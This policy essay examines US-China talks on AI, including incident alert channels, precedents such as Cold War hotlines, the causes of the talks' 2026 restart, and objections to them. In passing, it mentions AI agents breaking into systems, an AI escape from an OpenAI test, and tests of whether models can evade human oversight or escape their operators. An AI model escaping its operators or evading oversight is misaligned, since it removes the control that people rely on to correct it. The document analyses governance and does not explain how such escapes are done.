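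Naming the servers and switching them off would not prove that the government didn't order the attack, because a government that had ordered it could do the same. As in the Thailand group's role-play, the excuse would need evidence of earlier testing, so the company's test records would matter in the following days. OpenAI wrote a 37-page report after the Hugging Face intrusion, and a similar report could go to the Chinese government with the sensitive details removed.

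Chinese engineers at the port noticed the breach before US officials knew where the agents had gone. If the channel had carried only warnings from the model's owner, the engineers would have had to wait half an hour for one. They should also be able to use the channel to ask whether anyone in the United States recognises the addresses involved and can shut them down.

Reversing the countries makes the case harder. If an unknown person runs a downloaded Chinese model on rented servers in a third country and it breaks into an American hospital, Beijing has nothing to report. Asking China could still help the Americans, because the model's developer might know a weakness that would help to stop it. But they would have to ask without implying that China was responsible.

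### A hotline, a pledge and an unanswered call

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Soviet diplomats in Washington sent their messages by telegraph runner. The United States and the Soviet Union came so close to nuclear war that they agreed on a direct line the following year, according to Lawfare, an American website on law and security. The line carried written text, which left less room for misunderstanding than a conversation through interpreters, and operators on both sides tested it around the clock.

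The 1963 hotline let US and Soviet leaders, who already knew which weapons were theirs, communicate faster. In an AI incident, the people sending messages may not know what their own country's systems have done, and a faster line would not help them find out. The incident may also damage the line. *Call me maybe*, a study of hotlines published by Founders Pledge, finds that existing hotlines mix Cold War equipment with modern technology and may fail in emergencies, including cyber operations. An AI channel that depended on ordinary networks could fail during the incident it was meant for.

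The 2015 agreement on commercial hacking is closer to the AI talks in subject. It may have reduced theft for a while before it broke down, but Kimmel gives no figures on this. Its test of intent would be even less useful for AI, because in the most worrying accidents no government intended anything. An alert should therefore describe what happened, which both sides can partly check, and leave intentions for later.

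The pledge also required China to give up something its companies profited from. A warning requires less sacrifice, and China has its own reasons to want one. It fears that American firms will build powerful hacking tools, deny China access to them and leave its telecommunications and logistics exposed, according to one contribution to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*.

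The most discouraging precedent is from 2023. After a Chinese balloon crossed the United States, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to reach his Chinese counterpart on the Defense Telephone Link, which the two countries had set up for crises. Kimmel recalls that the Chinese military did not connect the call. The equipment was in place, but answering was a political decision, and the Chinese side could show displeasure by not answering.

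Better equipment would not have changed that decision, but a different procedure might make such decisions matter less. A minister has to decide to take a call, whereas a duty officer can receive a written message without permission. The governments could state in advance that receiving an alert does not mean accepting the sender's account. Lawfare suggests that they could also agree to use existing hotlines for AI incidents. This would save time, but reports of civilian accidents would then go over military lines, including the line that China left unanswered.

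Regular use would also help, because officials who exchange messages every month will find it harder to ignore one in a crisis. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) make this case in the title of *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*, and Logogram also wants regular exchanges outside emergencies. IAPS uses the talks under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, in which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea, as its model. It argues that such talks last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides get something practical from them. Regular talks can still be cut off, as when China cancelled the maritime talks in 2022 after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan.

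The two governments could start by rehearsing with an incident that is already public. The Hugging Face intrusion would suit this well because it involved models from both countries. Officials could send each other the messages they would have wanted that week in July and see how long an engineer on the other side took to answer.

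## Why do the dialogues multiply at some times and stop at others?

The American and Chinese governments have held formal talks on AI twice, and both times their presidents had agreed to them months earlier. Summits are therefore the best single explanation of when official talks happen. Unofficial talks don't need such an agreement. They increased in 2023, before the official talks began, and continued when those stopped.

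Two meetings with one long gap between them cannot prove any theory of what starts or ends such talks, but their dates can rule some out. A cause has to come before its effect, and a supposed cause that was present for a year without any talks following cannot be enough by itself.

| Possible cause | Episode that fits best | Episode that does not fit |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders' summits | New York talks three days before Xi's US visit, 2026 | Busan summit, 2025: no talks on AI followed |
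| Political crises | China's suspension of dialogues over Taiwan, 2022 | Balloon crisis, 2023: unofficial talks grew that year |
| Change of government | Trump's return, January 2025 | The gap had begun eight months earlier |
| Leaps in AI capability | Claude Mythos, April 2026 | DeepSeek's success in early 2025 |
| AI incidents | Report of a near-boarding, September 2026, but only by date | More recorded incidents in 2025, no official talks |
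| Export controls on chips | Geneva, 2024: China turned the talks to chips | Shenzhen summit, 2026: held three days after new limits |
| Trade truce | New York, 2026: trade officials added AI to their agenda | The truce's first ten months: no official talks on AI |
| Money for unofficial talks | A grant that paid for a session on AI and biology | Senior Westerners' growing reluctance to meet Chinese counterparts |

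### Summits and the trade truce

When presidents meet, their officials need something to announce. An AI dialogue is easy to agree to and, as Kimmel points out, can fill out a list of results when the two sides agree on little else. A second summit soon afterwards puts pressure on officials to hold the talks. Ryan Hass said on the Brookings podcast that Trump and Xi announced AI talks in May 2026 knowing they would meet again in September, which created an expectation of some progress by then. The officials met in New York three days before that second meeting.

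Neither a summit nor a deadline guarantees talks. No official talks on AI followed the Busan summit of October 2025, and the working session promised for November 2026 seems not to have taken place.

The trade truce made AI talks easier to arrange because a few senior officials were already meeting. Before the Beijing summit, Hunnicutt and Bose (2026) reported that the presidents would discuss AI, Iran, Taiwan and nuclear weapons, and consider extending a deal on critical minerals. China proposed that Bessent and its vice finance minister, Liao Min, lead the AI dialogue, according to one source in Republic World's *Trump–Xi Summit Puts AI Rivalry in Spotlight Amid Mythos Model Shockwaves*. Neither man's ministry specialises in AI, so Beijing probably chose them because they already dealt with each other.

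But Trump and Xi made their trade deal in Busan almost 11 months before the New York talks, and for most of that time nobody added AI to the trade agenda. The deal explains why Bessent led the talks, but not why the two governments agreed to them in the spring of 2026.

### Crises end some talks and spare others

In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. China responded by suspending several military and law-enforcement dialogues and talks on climate change, according to Kimmel. Suspending talks lets a government show anger without damaging trade, and is easy to reverse. Kimmel says major cutbacks in contact also resulted from earlier crises, including NATO's bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade and the collision of an American EP-3 surveillance plane with a Chinese jet.

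Of the talks China suspended in 2022, the climate talks are the most worrying loss for AI dialogue. Climate change harms both countries and neither can stop it alone. The main argument for talking about AI is the same, yet this shared interest did not protect the climate talks. There was no official AI dialogue to suspend in 2022, so the episode shows only what could happen to one.

Other crises have had less effect. Unofficial talks on AI increased in 2023 despite the balloon crisis early that year, and in November the US and Chinese presidents agreed to hold official ones. Trump still went to Beijing in May 2026, though the war with Iran had delayed his trip, according to China Books Review's *Before parity*.

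On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "distillation", or training a model on the answers of a rival's model. China's foreign ministry told Washington to stop making groundless accusations. The New York talks still went ahead 12 days later, as Wang Zhiyuan notes. Perhaps neither government wanted to spoil Xi's visit. If so, a crisis will be more likely to disrupt AI talks when no summit is near.

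### The gap after Geneva

Trump's return to office in January 2025 is the obvious explanation for the 28 months without official talks. A new government often drops its predecessor's channels, and the officials who ran them leave. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that he urged the incoming team to continue the AI dialogue, but "they didn't seem particularly interested in it" (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). Sullivan has a reason to blame his successors, but Trump's government did go 20 months without formal AI talks with China.

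But the gap began under Biden, eight months before Trump's inauguration. Four people who attended the Geneva meeting told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as academic. A few months later, the United States hosted a meeting of AI safety institutes in San Francisco and did not invite China, according to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*.

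Disappointment with Geneva, and perhaps the approaching American election, had stalled the talks before Trump took office, and his government did not resume them at first. A change of government can't explain the restart, because the same government that had ignored the dialogue later revived it.

### Did Claude Mythos restart the talks?

The dates of the restart matter for two claims, one about Anthropic's model Claude Mythos and one about a Chinese ship.

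| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January and February | Chinese experts call publicly for official talks and cooperation on AI risks |
| Spring | US forces reportedly come close to boarding a Chinese ship |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview |
| 24 April | A US Treasury official says AI will be on the summit agenda |
| 10 May | A senior US official says the White House wants a channel on AI |
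| Mid-May | Trump and Xi agree in Beijing to official talks |
| July | Reuters reports that the talks are planned for September |
| 18 September | CNN reports the story of the ship |
| 20 September | The talks take place, and Bessent proposes an alert system |

Geopolitechs argues that governments often act on a new technology only after a shock. Its examples include the Chernobyl disaster, which led to international reporting of nuclear accidents. Mythos, which could reportedly turn the software flaws it found into working attacks, may have been such a shock.

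Other evidence besides the order of events supports this. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm about Mythos in both capitals had prompted quiet discussions before the summit about reviving talks on an emergency channel. The newspaper also reported that Bessent was "spooked" after discussing the vulnerabilities of America's largest banks with their leaders, and advised colleagues that the government should review future models. In a CNBC interview during the summit, partly published by Geopolitechs, he described Mythos as a sudden jump in power shortly before discussing the talks with China. Sullivan, who had seen the same government ignore the dialogue, said its attitude had changed "in the past few weeks".

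No other proposed cause has comparable testimony from people close to the decision. Most of these officials are anonymous, though, and all are American. They also had a reason to prefer this explanation, because alarm about a dangerous model sounds like a better motive than a shortage of things to announce.

Geopolitechs suggests that Americans alarmed by Mythos, an American model, turned to China because they expected Chinese developers to catch up soon. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put China six to 12 months behind Mythos, and the US government's testing centre reportedly put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the best American models. If the United States alone reviewed such models before release and kept them from criminals, its developers would lose time to Chinese competitors and the criminals could get a Chinese equivalent.

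Bessent gave a different reason for China's interest, saying Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails because the United States was ahead, according to *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026). Both explanations could be right, since Washington may fear that China will catch up while Beijing fears being left behind. Daniel Remler, a former State Department official who took part in the Geneva talks, told the Los Angeles Times that the model had impressed many Chinese technologists "to the point of despair".

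But Chinese interest in talks predated Mythos. Concordia AI reports that at Davos in January 2026, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for reviving the official dialogue. The next month, the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying urged cooperation on catastrophic risks. Neither spoke for the government, but Xi had raised AI with Trump in Busan the previous autumn. Mythos therefore probably changed more minds in Washington than in Beijing.

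The timing of the summit also mattered. Expectations for it had been falling until Mythos gave it "renewed purpose", in the words of China Books Review. The war with Iran had delayed the summit until about five weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April. If the presidents had met before the announcement, Mythos could not have influenced their agenda. Without any summit, American alarm might have led only to new rules at home.

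An earlier advance, DeepSeek's model of early 2025, showed that China was closer behind than many Americans had thought, but no official talks followed. One possible reason is that DeepSeek made Americans worry about losing a race, which gave them a reason to go faster rather than to talk to a rival, while Mythos made them worry about their banks, which did give them a reason to talk. Even so, the governments took more than five months after the Mythos announcement to hold the New York talks.

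### The ship that US forces nearly boarded

On 18 September 2026, two days before the New York talks, CNN reported that false intelligence produced with AI had nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East. This happened that spring, during the war with Iran. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) summarizes CNN's report in detail.

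An analyst at US Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn this finding into an intelligence report that looked like any other and circulated in the military. Aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely at the intelligence and called off the operation. One of CNN's sources said the episode "almost started a war".

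The story relies on four anonymous sources, two of whom said that armed personnel were preparing to board. CNN did not establish what the ship was carrying and, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), did not say where it was going. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson claimed to know nothing about the incident, according to Wang Zhiyuan.

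Wang suggests that the incident led to the new channel for AI incidents. He points to the timing of CNN's report on 18 September, the talks on the 20th and the published agreement on the 26th. He admits that neither government has connected the events. The summary above his essay goes further and calls the incident the direct cause.

CNN's report can't have caused the talks, because Reuters had already reported in July that they were planned for September, as Quartz noted at the time. The idea of an emergency channel is even older. According to the Los Angeles Times, Xi and his foreign minister seemed convinced in November 2023 that one was needed, and American officials were exploring it again in May 2026. At most, the report could have made the negotiators more willing to agree in the final days.

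The incident might have mattered earlier, since some American officials had known about it for months. If it happened before mid-May, it could have added to their interest in a channel, and they would have had good reason to keep quiet about it. But no official is known to have said that it added to their interest. When Bessent presented the alert system, he argued that cross-border activities need more transparency. The report of his remarks in *Bessent* (Sedensky, 2026) does not mention the ship.

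The channel would also have helped little in this case. The Americans learned that the chatbot was wrong only when they checked its work, and by then they could call off the boarding themselves. Better checking would have prevented the danger, and the United States could improve its checking without China.

Chinese analysts used the story to argue for cooperation. Shen Yi of Fudan University said the two countries needed ways to stop technical failures from becoming security crises (Feng, 2026, *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*). That argument holds whether or not the incident was connected to the talks.

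AI incidents in general are a poor predictor of when governments talk. Wang Zhiyuan cites a Stanford report that counted 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, yet the two governments held no formal talks on AI in 2025. The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 came after the presidents agreed on talks, so it could have influenced only what officials discussed.

### Export controls

American limits on chips can both bring China to the talks and make it distrust them. China used the Geneva meeting to press for the limits to be removed, and chips may have helped draw it to talks in 2026 too. Before the Beijing summit, the US Congress was considering the MATCH Act, a bill to further restrict China's access to semiconductor supply chains. An analyst quoted by Republic World thought Beijing had a crucial opportunity to get Washington to block the bill.

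The restart does not look like a reward for access to chips, though. The American government had reportedly licensed sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to some Chinese firms, but none of the chips had reportedly reached China by the Beijing summit, because the Communist Party restricted purchases, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. In September, Greer said that chip controls were not on the agenda in New York.

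The clearest evidence that new controls need not end contact is that Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the United States tightened its limits. *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* (Stan, 2026) reports that on the eve of the meeting, Xi called on Asia-Pacific economies to coordinate more closely on AI. Xi was hosting APEC that week, so cancelling the meeting would have embarrassed him as well as Trump.

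But a summit is harder to cancel than a working session. If the November AI session did not take place, the new limits may have been one reason, although nobody has said so publicly. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the limits and the unfinished tariff deal to test relations after the summit.

### One restart with several possible causes

In the spring of 2026, the United States and China had a summit to prepare and a trade truce to protect, a frightening new model called Mythos had appeared, and the Chinese government was willing to talk. These causes probably reinforced each other. Most plausibly, Mythos made American officials want talks, the summit gave them an occasion, and the trade negotiators gave them a channel. But a single restart can't show whether the talks would have resumed if one of these causes had been missing.

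Future events could help show how much each cause matters. If the trade truce collapses and the AI dialogue continues, the truce was less important than it seems. Another shock like Mythos in a year without summits would show whether alarm alone can bring officials together.

### Why unofficial talks kept going

Unofficial talks follow a different timetable because they depend on different people. Organisers need participants, visas and money, and participants need their governments to tolerate the talks but don't need instructions from them. By early 2023, two changes had made such talks more likely. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, had made many more experts want to discuss AI, and China had reopened its borders in January after nearly three years of pandemic restrictions, so people could meet in person again. Concordia AI found that dialogues increased that year, but this doesn't show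 how much each change contributed.

Money must matter too, but its effect over time is unknown because there is no public record of yearly spending to compare with the number of talks. A grant recommended by Founders Pledge paid for a session on AI and biology that might not have happened otherwise. In May 2026 Coefficient Giving, a large funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, was hiring grantmakers with a background in China, according to ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*. It may have been planning to support more dialogues, but the job notice does not mention them.

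Taking part also carries a political risk that funding can't remove. Kwan Yee Ng, who leads Concordia AI's international governance work, said in May 2026 that it had become "increasingly difficult" to get senior Western figures to engage directly with China on AI. She hoped that a positive signal from the Beijing summit would help, Republic World reported. If she is right, official talks make unofficial ones easier to organise, and a long gap in official talks may eventually weaken both.

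There is little sign that unofficial talks expand to fill a gap in official ones. The CISS–Brookings talks, for example, did not speed up after Geneva. The total number of dialogues appears to have grown, which could be a response to the gap but could equally reflect growing interest in AI.

Unofficial talks on AI governance continued while the governments were not discussing it. Geopolitechs, whose author took part in some of these talks, recalls that American experts argued for early-warning systems and for sharing incident reports across borders. Some Chinese participants asked why the United States should lead the conversation when it had no basic federal AI rules of its own. Participants could argue about a warning system for years, but they had no power to set one up. In September 2026, within a week of Bessent's proposal, the two governments agreed to create one.

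## What are the objections to these talks, and how are they answered?

Critics in both China and the United States suspect the other country's government of using AI safety to gain an advantage. Chris McGuire, who led AI policy towards China on Biden's National Security Council, gives a detailed American version of this objection in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written just before the Beijing summit of May 2026. He thinks Beijing fears falling further behind more than it fears terrorists with dangerous models, and so treats safety talks as a way to get American technology. He still accepts a dialogue if it covers only safety and the United States tightens its export controls at the same time.

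### Delay, status and chips

According to Kimmel, American hawks think long negotiations suit China because they delay changes it does not want. For example, officials in Washington might put off new sanctions to avoid spoiling the next meeting.

The talks have not visibly had this effect so far. In November 2026, after spying allegations connected with Nvidia, Congress was considering several bills to tighten chip controls, and the Commerce Department was finishing its own new rules. MacCarthy (2026), in *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track*, expected the AI dialogue to survive all this. The Commerce Department then tightened its controls three days before the Shenzhen summit.

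Xiao suggests that both governments avoid new sanctions and technology restrictions just before a dialogue. The hawks would have a better case if Washington agreed, because with a session every two months and a one-month pause before each, the United States could impose new measures only half the time.

China pressed for relief from chip controls in Geneva, but such relief may matter less to it now. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said the two sides did not discuss these controls at the Beijing summit. Trivium China's *Chip export controls absent from China-US summit* (2026) reports that China had itself been restricting imports of American chips. MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) also links the lack of discussion to China's push for self-sufficiency.

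At an unofficial meeting in Singapore hosted by the Carnegie Endowment, a representative of a Chinese think tank pressed Anthropic for access to Claude Mythos, and the company refused. American officials believed that Beijing had almost certainly approved the request, according to TelecomLive's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks*, which summarises a New York Times report. The episode supports McGuire's suspicion, but it also shows that Americans can attend such a meeting and refuse a request. Scott Singer's commentary for the Carnegie Endowment (2026) supports official talks but likewise rules out trading chips for safety promises.

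Finally, the hawks worry that the talks let China look like a "responsible power" without doing anything. But the talks improve the United States' reputation in the same way, and once China has a reputation for responsibility, outsiders can hold it to that standard. According to Concordia AI figures cited in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026), only five of ten leading Chinese developers published safety test results with any release over the past year. Thorbecke thinks Beijing should raise standards among its own companies before it tries to write rules for other countries.

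### Promises that nobody can check

Critics of China also point to its record on past agreements. The 2015 pledge on commercial hacking did not last, and Kimmel adds complaints about slow enforcement of trade commitments. Guest and Williams note that China belongs to the main agreements against the spread of nuclear weapons, but the United States says it has not always complied, for instance in its nuclear exports to Pakistan.

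McGuire's more fundamental objection is that he expects Chinese officials to reject a limit on China's AI, or else to accept it and cheat, since nobody could verify compliance. Leading Chinese military strategists have described arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and believe that concessions to Washington contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. He thinks officials who have learned that lesson would see a limit on China's AI as a trap.

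He makes an exception for the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but calls nuclear weapons "likely a class of one" because neither country would willingly give up the advantages of AI elsewhere in its armed forces. The wider understanding on military decisions that Bessent reported after Shenzhen would count against this prediction if China confirmed it. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained by late November how that understanding would work.

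One answer, from MacCarthy and Schonander, is to keep the official dialogue a modest exchange of technical practices, without negotiation, so that neither country makes promises it could break. This meets the objection, but an exchange of practices cannot stop either country from building a dangerous model.

Another answer is that China sometimes does what it has agreed to do. Karman Lucero, in Project Syndicate's *Managing the Sino-American AI Race* (August 2024), cites its action against fentanyl factories. Biden raised the matter with Xi, the two leaders reached a political agreement, and unofficial talks and police cooperation then began to produce results. But it is much easier for investigators to find a drug factory than to learn what a company is training in a data centre.

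### What a conversation can give away

The objection about leaks also applies to unofficial talks. Guest and Williams of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), who have analysed it most carefully, distinguish "proliferation", or spreading the know-how to build more dangerous AI, from "unintended capabilities disclosure", or revealing how advanced a country's or company's AI is when its government wants that kept secret.

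An engineer who explains to a rival how her company trains its models to find software flaws is contributing to proliferation. If she mentions only that an unreleased model can already break into banking systems, she discloses a capability but not how to build it.

Participants may disclose sensitive information on purpose, hoping to build trust, or reveal it by accident while discussing something else. Listeners can also draw conclusions from remarks that seem harmless. If they hear that a company has just started testing whether its models can help with biological weapons, they may infer that the models are getting close to being able to do so. A rival could use this information to attack a weak point, or act more boldly because it knows what it faces.

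Disclosure might also speed up the race to build advanced AI, but Guest and Williams find the theory inconclusive. In one formal model, more information about rivals makes the race more dangerous, but in a later model this happens only when a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning.

They then sort possible subjects by risk. As a rule, a subject is safer if people can discuss it usefully without private information about particular models.

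| Subject | Lower risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|
| Companies' safety practices | Lessons from risk assessments and outside audits | Details of an audit that expose a model's design or training data |
| National rules | Whether to have one AI regulator or several | Which dangers are most urgent, judging by unreleased models |
| International rules | Red lines and new institutions | Private evidence about which abilities will emerge next |
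| Keeping AI from third parties | When researchers should withhold results | How companies protect their models from theft |
| Safety methods | Detecting abnormal behaviour | Better use of human feedback in training, which also makes models more useful |
| Tests of models | Whether a model could evade human oversight | Whether a model could help build a weapon |

The last row depends on how testers work. To find out the worst a model can do, they often use special prompts or extra training to bring out the dangerous ability. A good test for help with biological weapons may therefore teach a rival how to get that help. A rival would find it harder to turn a model's ability to escape its operators into a weapon, but methods for testing that ability might still help someone build more capable AI agents.

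Another objection is that a filtering technique an American shares for blocking bomb-making instructions could also help block political speech. Chinese rules require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values".

This sorting helps organisers plan an agenda, but the safest discussions are often the least informative. Guest and Williams acknowledge that talks on several subjects would be more productive if participants could use unpublished findings. They also do not address espionage against attendees, which no choice of subject can prevent.

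### Talks as a source of intelligence

Some former American officials see the same flow of information as a reason to talk. In July 2026, Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, called dialogue a matter of "self-preservation". She said it shows Americans where China is going with AI, what has worked there and what has failed. She also asked whether Americans wanted to cut themselves off from understanding China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it" (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*).

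How much the United States would gain from the talks is uncertain. Chinese developers release most of their models openly, so Americans can test them without meeting anybody. It is harder to learn about failures and plans from a downloaded model, and Chu has a point there. But American companies keep their strongest models private, so American participants have more that they could accidentally reveal.

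Her argument may also backfire, because a Chinese official who read it would have good reason to send somebody who knew very little. Thorbecke's version is easier for both governments to accept. Each needs to see enough of what the other fears, and of what the other is doing about those fears, to keep suspicion from becoming an excuse for recklessness.

### Chinese fears of containment

Lucero wrote in 2024 that many Chinese experts considered the American negotiating strategy disingenuous, or a gambit to lock China into second place. The dangers of AI seemed distant to them, while chip controls were already hurting Chinese companies. Thorbecke reports that Xi opposed "overstretching the national security concept" in July 2026.

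McGuire's essay will not reassure them. McGuire, a former official once responsible for this policy, openly recommends that Washington combine safety talks with a "maximum pressure" campaign to widen its lead.

James Walkinshaw, a Democratic congressman, gave a common answer in November 2026 when he said that the Chinese Communist Party does not want rogue AI agents hacking its systems and water authorities any more than Americans do (Robles and DiMolfetta, 2026, *Ongoing AI dialogue with China is necessary in coming Congress*). Chinese research supports this view. By Concordia AI's count, the monthly number of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety rose by roughly 60% between June 2025 and April 2026. MacCarthy writes that an expert committee affiliated with China's internet regulator has also published a report on frontier AI that assesses risks much as Western researchers do. This evidence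 shows that China could benefit from the talks even if Washington wants to contain it, a possibility the evidence does not rule out.

#### Who writes the rules

On 30 August 2026, three weeks before the New York talks, the state media account Yuyuan Tantian accused the United States of trying to turn its own "safety boundaries" into global rules. It wanted all participants to decide together how to distinguish genuine threats from competition. It also said that before any "substantive" discussion, Washington would have to prove that American companies faced the same safety, disclosure and audit rules. Beijing often uses the account to signal official thinking, according to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026).

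The American government could hardly give that proof, because it cannot stop a company from releasing a model. Lucero explains that American courts may treat some computer code as protected speech, which would make stricter rules difficult. The New York talks went ahead without any public sign that Washington had met the condition.

The complaint about one-sided rules is still reasonable, and drafting the rules jointly would answer most of it. But China would have to do its share, starting by publishing the clear agenda that Xiao found missing.

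#### Openness from the side that is behind

Some kinds of openness are riskier for a country that is behind in AI. Kimmel gives the example of Plan A, a proposal for governments to declare their computing power and pause AI training by 2029. China might see this as a covert way to contain it. McGuire expects China to produce only about 2% as much AI computing power in 2026 as American firms, so a declaration would reveal how far behind it is, and a pause would keep it from catching up.

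The objection is much weaker against sharing information about incidents. American companies run the most capable agents, and the best-known escape so far was from an OpenAI test, so the United States would probably have more to report than China. Kimmel suggests starting with exchanges like these, which require little of either country. Such exchanges would not make a pause more attractive to China.

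### Should two countries decide for everyone?

In September 2026 Senator Maria Cantwell and 16 colleagues asked Trump to negotiate a formal agreement with Xi on "global standards" for developing, testing and using frontier AI, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. Two governments would therefore negotiate standards for the whole world.

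Cai Cuihong has warned against a "closed club" of technological powers, according to a summary by Concordia AI. Her warning applies to talks between the United States and China, although her own country would be one of the two members. If Washington and Beijing agreed to stop the open release of the most capable models, a hospital or software company in Brazil could lose a tool it relied on, and Brazil would have had no say.

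Defenders of a two-country approach reply that nobody else can do much about the most capable models. That is a good reason to let the two governments start, though only a weak one to let them finish alone. The objection to a two-country approach hardly applies to an incident channel, which binds no other country. An AI agent could still cause damage in a third country, but the two governments could agree to pass alerts on to any country affected. Standards for all countries would need a wider forum, such as the UN dialogue that began in July.

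### What better design can and cannot fix

Organisers can reduce leaks by keeping the riskiest subjects off the agenda, and governments can refuse to bargain over chips. Governments can also answer much of the complaint about who writes the rules by drafting definitions together and bringing in other countries before anything becomes a global rule. Delay depends partly on how the talks are designed, since Washington can keep making policy while they continue.

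No agenda for the talks can settle whether Beijing wants only to catch up or Washington wants only to stay ahead, because these are suspicions about aims. Each government may well want both safety and advantage. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News in *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that both have an interest in avoiding a catastrophe, but that their belief in AI's competitive value makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

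Beijing's aims may also be less settled than its critics assume. A speaker on the ChinaTalk podcast recalled asking people involved in Chinese policy about AI safety in September 2025. They said the subject was on the agenda but they did not yet know what they thought about it.

American strategists disagree most about what would change China's aims. McGuire wants to extend the American lead from eight months to 18 or 24. He argues that China would then fear American AI enough to accept limits in return for modest ones on the United States. Lawder reports a remark by Bessent that fits this theory, that Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails because America was ahead. Kimmel draws the opposite lesson from nuclear weapons, where China appears to be racing for parity rather than negotiating from behind. If Kimmel is right, maximum pressure would delay the agreement McGuire hopes it will bring.

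Actions that involve some sacrifice would reveal more about either government's aims than further statements. China could report an embarrassing failure of one of its own models, for instance, or the United States could warn China about a software flaw that American intelligence might have preferred to keep for itself.
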